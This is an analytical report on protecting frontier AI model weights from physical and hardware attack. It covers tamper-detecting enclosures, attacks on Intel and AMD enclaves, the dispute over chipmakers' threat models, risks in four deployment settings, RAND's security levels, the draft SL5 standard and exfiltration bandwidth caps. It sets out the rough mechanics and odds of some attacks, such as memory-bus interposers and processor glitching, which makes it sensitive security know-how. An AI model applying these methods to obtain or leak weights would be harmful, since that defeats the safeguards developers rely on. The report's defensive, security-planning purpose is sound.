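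The response to detected tampering should depend on how reliable the detection is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an enclosure that erases its secrets when it detects tampering and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing many tiny fuses. The detection circuit would be separate from the processor that checks how the chip is used, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Destroying the chip makes sense for the proposal's purpose, which is to stop an owner from breaking a commitment about future use, but it seems excessive for protecting weights. Withholding the storage key until someone inspects the server gives much of the same protection, and a false alarm then causes some downtime instead of destroying an accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similarly mild measure, in which each accelerator regularly sends an "all OK" signal and the operator investigates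 any that stop.

Work in 2025 and 2026 has produced designs and requirements for AI hardware, but public test results still come from ordinary computers. A hardware security module that holds the storage key produces little heat and rarely needs opening, so a tamper-detecting mesh suits it well. Restart counts, lid switches and inspected seals are practical for the accelerators now, though none alone would stop a well-prepared insider. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

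*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, aims to protect weights against such states. It calls for tamper protection around compute cores and any accelerator memory that holds unencrypted data, and for inspecting components for tampering before use. It acknowledges that current commercial accelerators do not meet these requirements. Because these features take years to develop, the draft urges AI companies to negotiate with chipmakers while a product is still at the architecture stage.

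## Which attacks matter where weights are deployed

Tamper-protected accelerators are probably years away, so for now a server's protection against physical attack comes mainly from the building around it. Chipmakers, attack researchers and security planners for AI laboratories disagree about whether that protection is good enough and who is responsible for it.

### The dispute over responsibility

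Intel and AMD leave physical security to whoever runs the building. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (30 September 2025), AMD said it would not release a fix for an attack newly reported by the BadRAM researchers because the attack fell outside SEV-SNP's published threat model. AMD gave the same answer to TEE.fail four weeks later. Intel said TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope.

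Asad and colleagues argue that AMD was right to exclude physical attacks from what SEV-SNP is meant to stop, and that TEE.fail and Battering RAM confirm this. They write that SEV-SNP is designed to protect against hostile software. Stopping someone who physically possesses a running machine, they say, takes a different and much more expensive kind of protection, which the hosting company generally provides.

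AMD does not apply the exclusion strictly. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes flaws that could let an attacker with physical access run code on the Secure Processor. AMD said the attack was outside the threat model but released firmware updates in December 2025. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD's firmware also reports in attestation that it has checked memory for aliases at startup, so an owner can refuse a server that skipped the check. AMD seems to fix physical attacks when a firmware update is enough and to exclude those that would need new chips.

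Critics of the exclusion argue that customers pay for a TEE so that they don't have to trust the operator. The operator has physical access to its own machines, so a TEE that works only if the operator doesn't use that access still requires the customer to trust the operator. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to address.

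*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* quotes Moore, a security specialist with more than three decades of experience, who was surprised that Intel and AMD exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". The article notes that chipmakers and many of their customers promote TEEs for servers at the edge of a network, often in remote places where physical access is a leading threat. It also reports that more than a dozen organisations gave confusing, misleading or false assurances about TEEs.

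The critics' argument goes slightly too far, because a TEE does keep out administrators who can log in to a server from anywhere. The people who can still attack it by opening the server's case are a much smaller group. Rob Stubbs, commenting on Schneier's post, lists protection from malicious code on the same machine among a TEE's main benefits, and says a processor can hardly defend a whole system against physical attack. But customers cannot judge whether this protection is enough if the seller promises more than the TEE provides.

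Security planners for AI laboratories want both guarded buildings and tamper-protected accelerators. They expect states to recruit or plant insiders, so the hardware must withstand attacks by people the guards have let in. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to bring American AI systems to RAND's highest security level.

### Four deployment settings

The strength of each position depends on who controls the building. The table gives a rough assessment of the access an attacker would have in four settings.

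| Setting | Who can reach the hardware | For how long | Prize most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own guarded data centre | Its technicians, contractors and suppliers | Minutes to hours at a time | Storage key and weights on running servers |
| Rented cloud | The cloud company's staff and contractors | The whole lease, out of the developer's sight | Storage key at key release |
| Customer's or foreign government's premises | The host and anyone the host admits | Months or years | Everything on the machine |
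| Device in the field | Its owner or a thief | Unlimited, with spare devices to practise on | Key stored in the device, and the weights it unlocks |

In every setting, the owner should also release keys only to approved chips, as a defence against attestation keys extracted from purchased processors.

In a developer's own guarded data centre, the chipmakers' division of labour works because the company that supplies the guards also owns the weights. The most likely attacker is an insider. To use TEE.fail, a technician would need either an accomplice who administers the software or a way to break into it. A technician could glitch AMD's Secure Processor without an accomplice, but this would cause hundreds of restarts. The best defence is to give the technician's and administrator's jobs to different people and require two people to be present whenever anyone opens a server.

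Limits on who may use the weights don't control who can physically reach the hardware. RAND suggests that no more than 50 people have direct access to weights on an isolated network and that no more than 20 be able to copy them. A technician who replaces memory modules might not be on either list.

In a rented cloud, the provider has both the physical access and the software control that TEE.fail and Battering RAM require. A press account that Schneier quotes describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, though that presumably excludes the time needed to shut down the server and fit the interposer. Soldering the memory to the board would remove the slot the interposer uses, but a commenter on Schneier's post points out that attestation has no reasonable way to show that a server's memory is soldered.

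The cloud company's control over its own staff is the most important defence, and developers can usually check it only through contracts and audits. A registry or certificate that ties each chip to the company helps by excluding machines elsewhere. Developers can also rent whole machines, as RAND recommends from its third security level up, and keep the key service outside the cloud company's control. A developer that rents only floor space can bring in its own guards.

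When weights are deployed on the premises of a customer or foreign government, their owner has to rely on a host that may want to steal them. Zhu and colleagues assumed this setting for their Hermes attack. Link encryption now blocks that attack, provided the key service refuses any machine that has the encryption switched off. But the host can still try glitches, interposers and debug ports for as long as it likes, and if it has several machines, it can practice on some even if that ruins them. The owner can withhold the key after an unexplained restart, but the host can claim that a power cut caused it.

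A government can also use force. RAND recounts that on the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held at gunpoint employees who resisted. The best defence is to keep the most valuable models out of countries where the government might do this. An enclosure that erases its keys would help against a commercial customer, but it is a weak reason to trust a hostile state with frontier weights.

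Devices in the field include cars, robots and unattended edge servers. The attacks on the Tegra X2, the Xbox One, the RP2350 and secure elements are the closest precedents, because the attacker can own the device. A device that has to work offline must contain its own key, so the model's owner cannot withhold the key when something looks wrong. Giving each device a different key stops a thief from using one device's key on another, but every device decrypts the same model, so a thief needs to break only one. The best defence is to put a small model on the device and send difficult requests to a data centre.

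The chipmakers' exclusion of physical attacks is therefore reasonable when the weights are in the developer's own building, and acceptable when they are in a cloud whose operator the developer has good reason to trust. In the other two settings, the critics of this exclusion are right, because nobody the developer trusts is guarding the machine.

### RAND's security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop attackers in the operational capacity with the same number. It describes a model system for each level, based on interviews with more than 30 experts. The table lists the measures most relevant to physical attack. Each level also includes the measures from all lower levels.

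| Level | Physical and hardware measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Weights mainly in cloud companies' data centres; basic encryption | Not specified |
| SL2 | Guarded data centres; logged visitors; keys in a key-management system | Not specified |
| SL3 | Two locked or staffed checkpoints on every route to the servers; frequent searches for intruders and monthly searches for unauthorised devices | 2 |
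| SL4 | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output; no personal devices near the weights | 4 |
| SL5 | Complete network isolation; supervised access for everyone; rigorous device inspections | 8 |

If searches are monthly, an interposer could stay in place for weeks, far longer than an attacker needs to steal a key. Such searches are more useful for deterring attackers and for finding out afterwards what happened.

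SL4 requires independent layers of defense, but Intel's and AMD's TEEs assume that the building keeps physical attackers out. Someone who gets past the guards has therefore also weakened the TEE, so a company should not count the building's security and the TEE as fully independent layers against a physical attack.

RAND also wrote that probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale develop the expertise to penetrate hardware security. The cheap attacks by individuals and academic teams described earlier suggest this is too optimistic.

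The experts agreed much less about SL4 and SL5 than about the lower levels. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and said it would probably require help from national security agencies.

### The SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the SL5 standard in March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier that wants AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says the group also plans a roadmap and working prototypes. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips.

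The standard keeps weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single site. The buildings follow parts of the American government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and they must escort everyone else. The standard forbids wireless devices, cameras and microphones.

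The government rules also require guards to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how secrets are stored in the room. Suppose an intruder has already connected the equipment for the glitch on AMD's Zen 3 processor and sets off the alarm with the first attempt. At the speed and success rate that Buhren and Krachenfels measured, 5 minutes allows about 95 attempts and a 12% chance of success, and 15 minutes allows about 286 attempts and a 31% chance. A fast response helps, but an insider who never sets off the alarm has much more time, so the rule requiring two people probably matters more.

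Inside the building, the standard sets requirements for the hardware:

- **Tamper protection** must extend beyond the root of trust to every place where confidential data is in plaintext. The standard leaves the choice of mechanism open. Chipmakers must also guard against tampering during design and manufacture.
- **Interconnect encryption** must protect all data passing between accelerators. Data arriving from elsewhere must stay encrypted until it is inside the accelerator, so that the host never sees it in plaintext.
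- **Inspection** of critical components takes place before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. The company also tests a sample of accelerators to confirm that they deny the host access to memory and reject unsigned firmware.

Testing a sample can reveal a faulty design or widespread tampering, but it is weak against a targeted attack. If someone alters one accelerator in a delivery of 1,000 and the company tests 50, the chance that it tests the altered one is 5%.

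Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial accelerators fall short of the standard. NVIDIA's Blackwell depends on a TEE in the CPU to isolate its memory and verify its code, while the standard requires the accelerator to do both itself. They also say that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. That claim is too broad for NVIDIA, which counts interposers among the attacks it defends against, but it is true of the complete server, because Intel and AMD exclude interposers on the CPU's memory bus.

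An accelerator that did not depend on the CPU would be a substantial improvement. The owner's key service could check the accelerator's attestation and send the storage key directly to it. Only ciphertext would then reach the memory modules beside the CPU, so recording traffic on the CPU's memory bus, as in TEE.fail, would not reveal the key. Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require trusting the CPU. An attacker could still target the accelerator's own keys, so the standard also calls for tamper protection.

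One weakness is that a company's own security chief can certify its building, so the company would be judging expensive work it had paid for. The draft lists this as an open question.

### What a bandwidth cap can stop

The standard also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. The limit should make stealing the weights over the network impractically slow even if nobody notices the attempt. RAND gives 400 KB per hour as an example for one server. A thief may not need the whole model, because a copy with only four bits per weight can still perform well, and part of a model may be useful on its own. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, the limit has these effects:

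| What the thief sends | Size | Time at 400 KB per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 1 TB | 285 years |
| Four-bit copy | 500 GB | 143 years |
| A quarter of the four-bit copy | 125 GB | 36 years |
| Storage key | 32 bytes | 0.3 seconds |

The cap has to apply to total output. RAND also suggests a monthly quota of 1 GB per researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take 125 GB in two and a half months.

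The experts RAND consulted disagreed about such caps. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and seriously disruptive. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing legitimate traffic by processing results inside the enclave, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer. The approach works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that people need.

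A cap does not stop someone from carrying hardware out of the building. A single drive can hold several terabytes, and a recording device attached to an unencrypted link can store traffic for someone to collect later. If the drive is encrypted, the thief also needs the storage key, which is small enough to send out under the cap almost immediately. A stolen accelerator no longer holds the weights, but it still holds the secrets behind its attestation key.

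Under the standard, any transfer too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media, so authorised people will sometimes carry complete copies of the weights between buildings. The owner should keep the keys separate from the drives, account for every drive, search people at the exits and destroy failed drives on site.

### What companies say about their security

In her May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have been starting on SL4, and some seemed much further behind. This was her own assessment because, she said, laboratories did not state their levels publicly. She also said that some weights were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops. RAND's SL2 benchmark allows weights only on servers, so any laboratory that still kept weights on researchers' machines fell short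 of SL2 in that respect.

Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 standard. Thiergart and colleagues caution that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it, and contributing does not commit their employers to adopting it.

Two large companies have described measures against forged attestations. Google publishes a registry of the TDX servers in its cloud. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that Meta, which uses SEV-SNP for WhatsApp, said its additional protections would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers. Meta did not dispute that the attack could still extract secrets. Its statement concerned a messaging service, but measures against impersonation also do not protect model weights on a genuine server from someone who can open it.

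### Laboratory attacks and known thefts

No one is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights using any of these methods. Researchers carried out the attacks on equipment they controlled or had permission to attack. When TEE.fail became public in October 2025, there was no evidence that criminals or spies had used it.

Models have leaked in simpler ways than through physical attacks on hardware. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders. Thiergart describes a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design, which did not require a physical attack either.

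RAND describes a robbery at a Chicago data centre in which attackers overpowered a guard and stole servers, the fourth break-in at that site in two years. Almost 12% of more than 20,000 publicly reported data breaches in the United States had some physical element. These cases show that physical access is a realistic threat, but they are not evidence that anyone has defeated a TEE.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A theft using a stolen attestation key might also look like an ordinary key request, so the owner might never learn of it.
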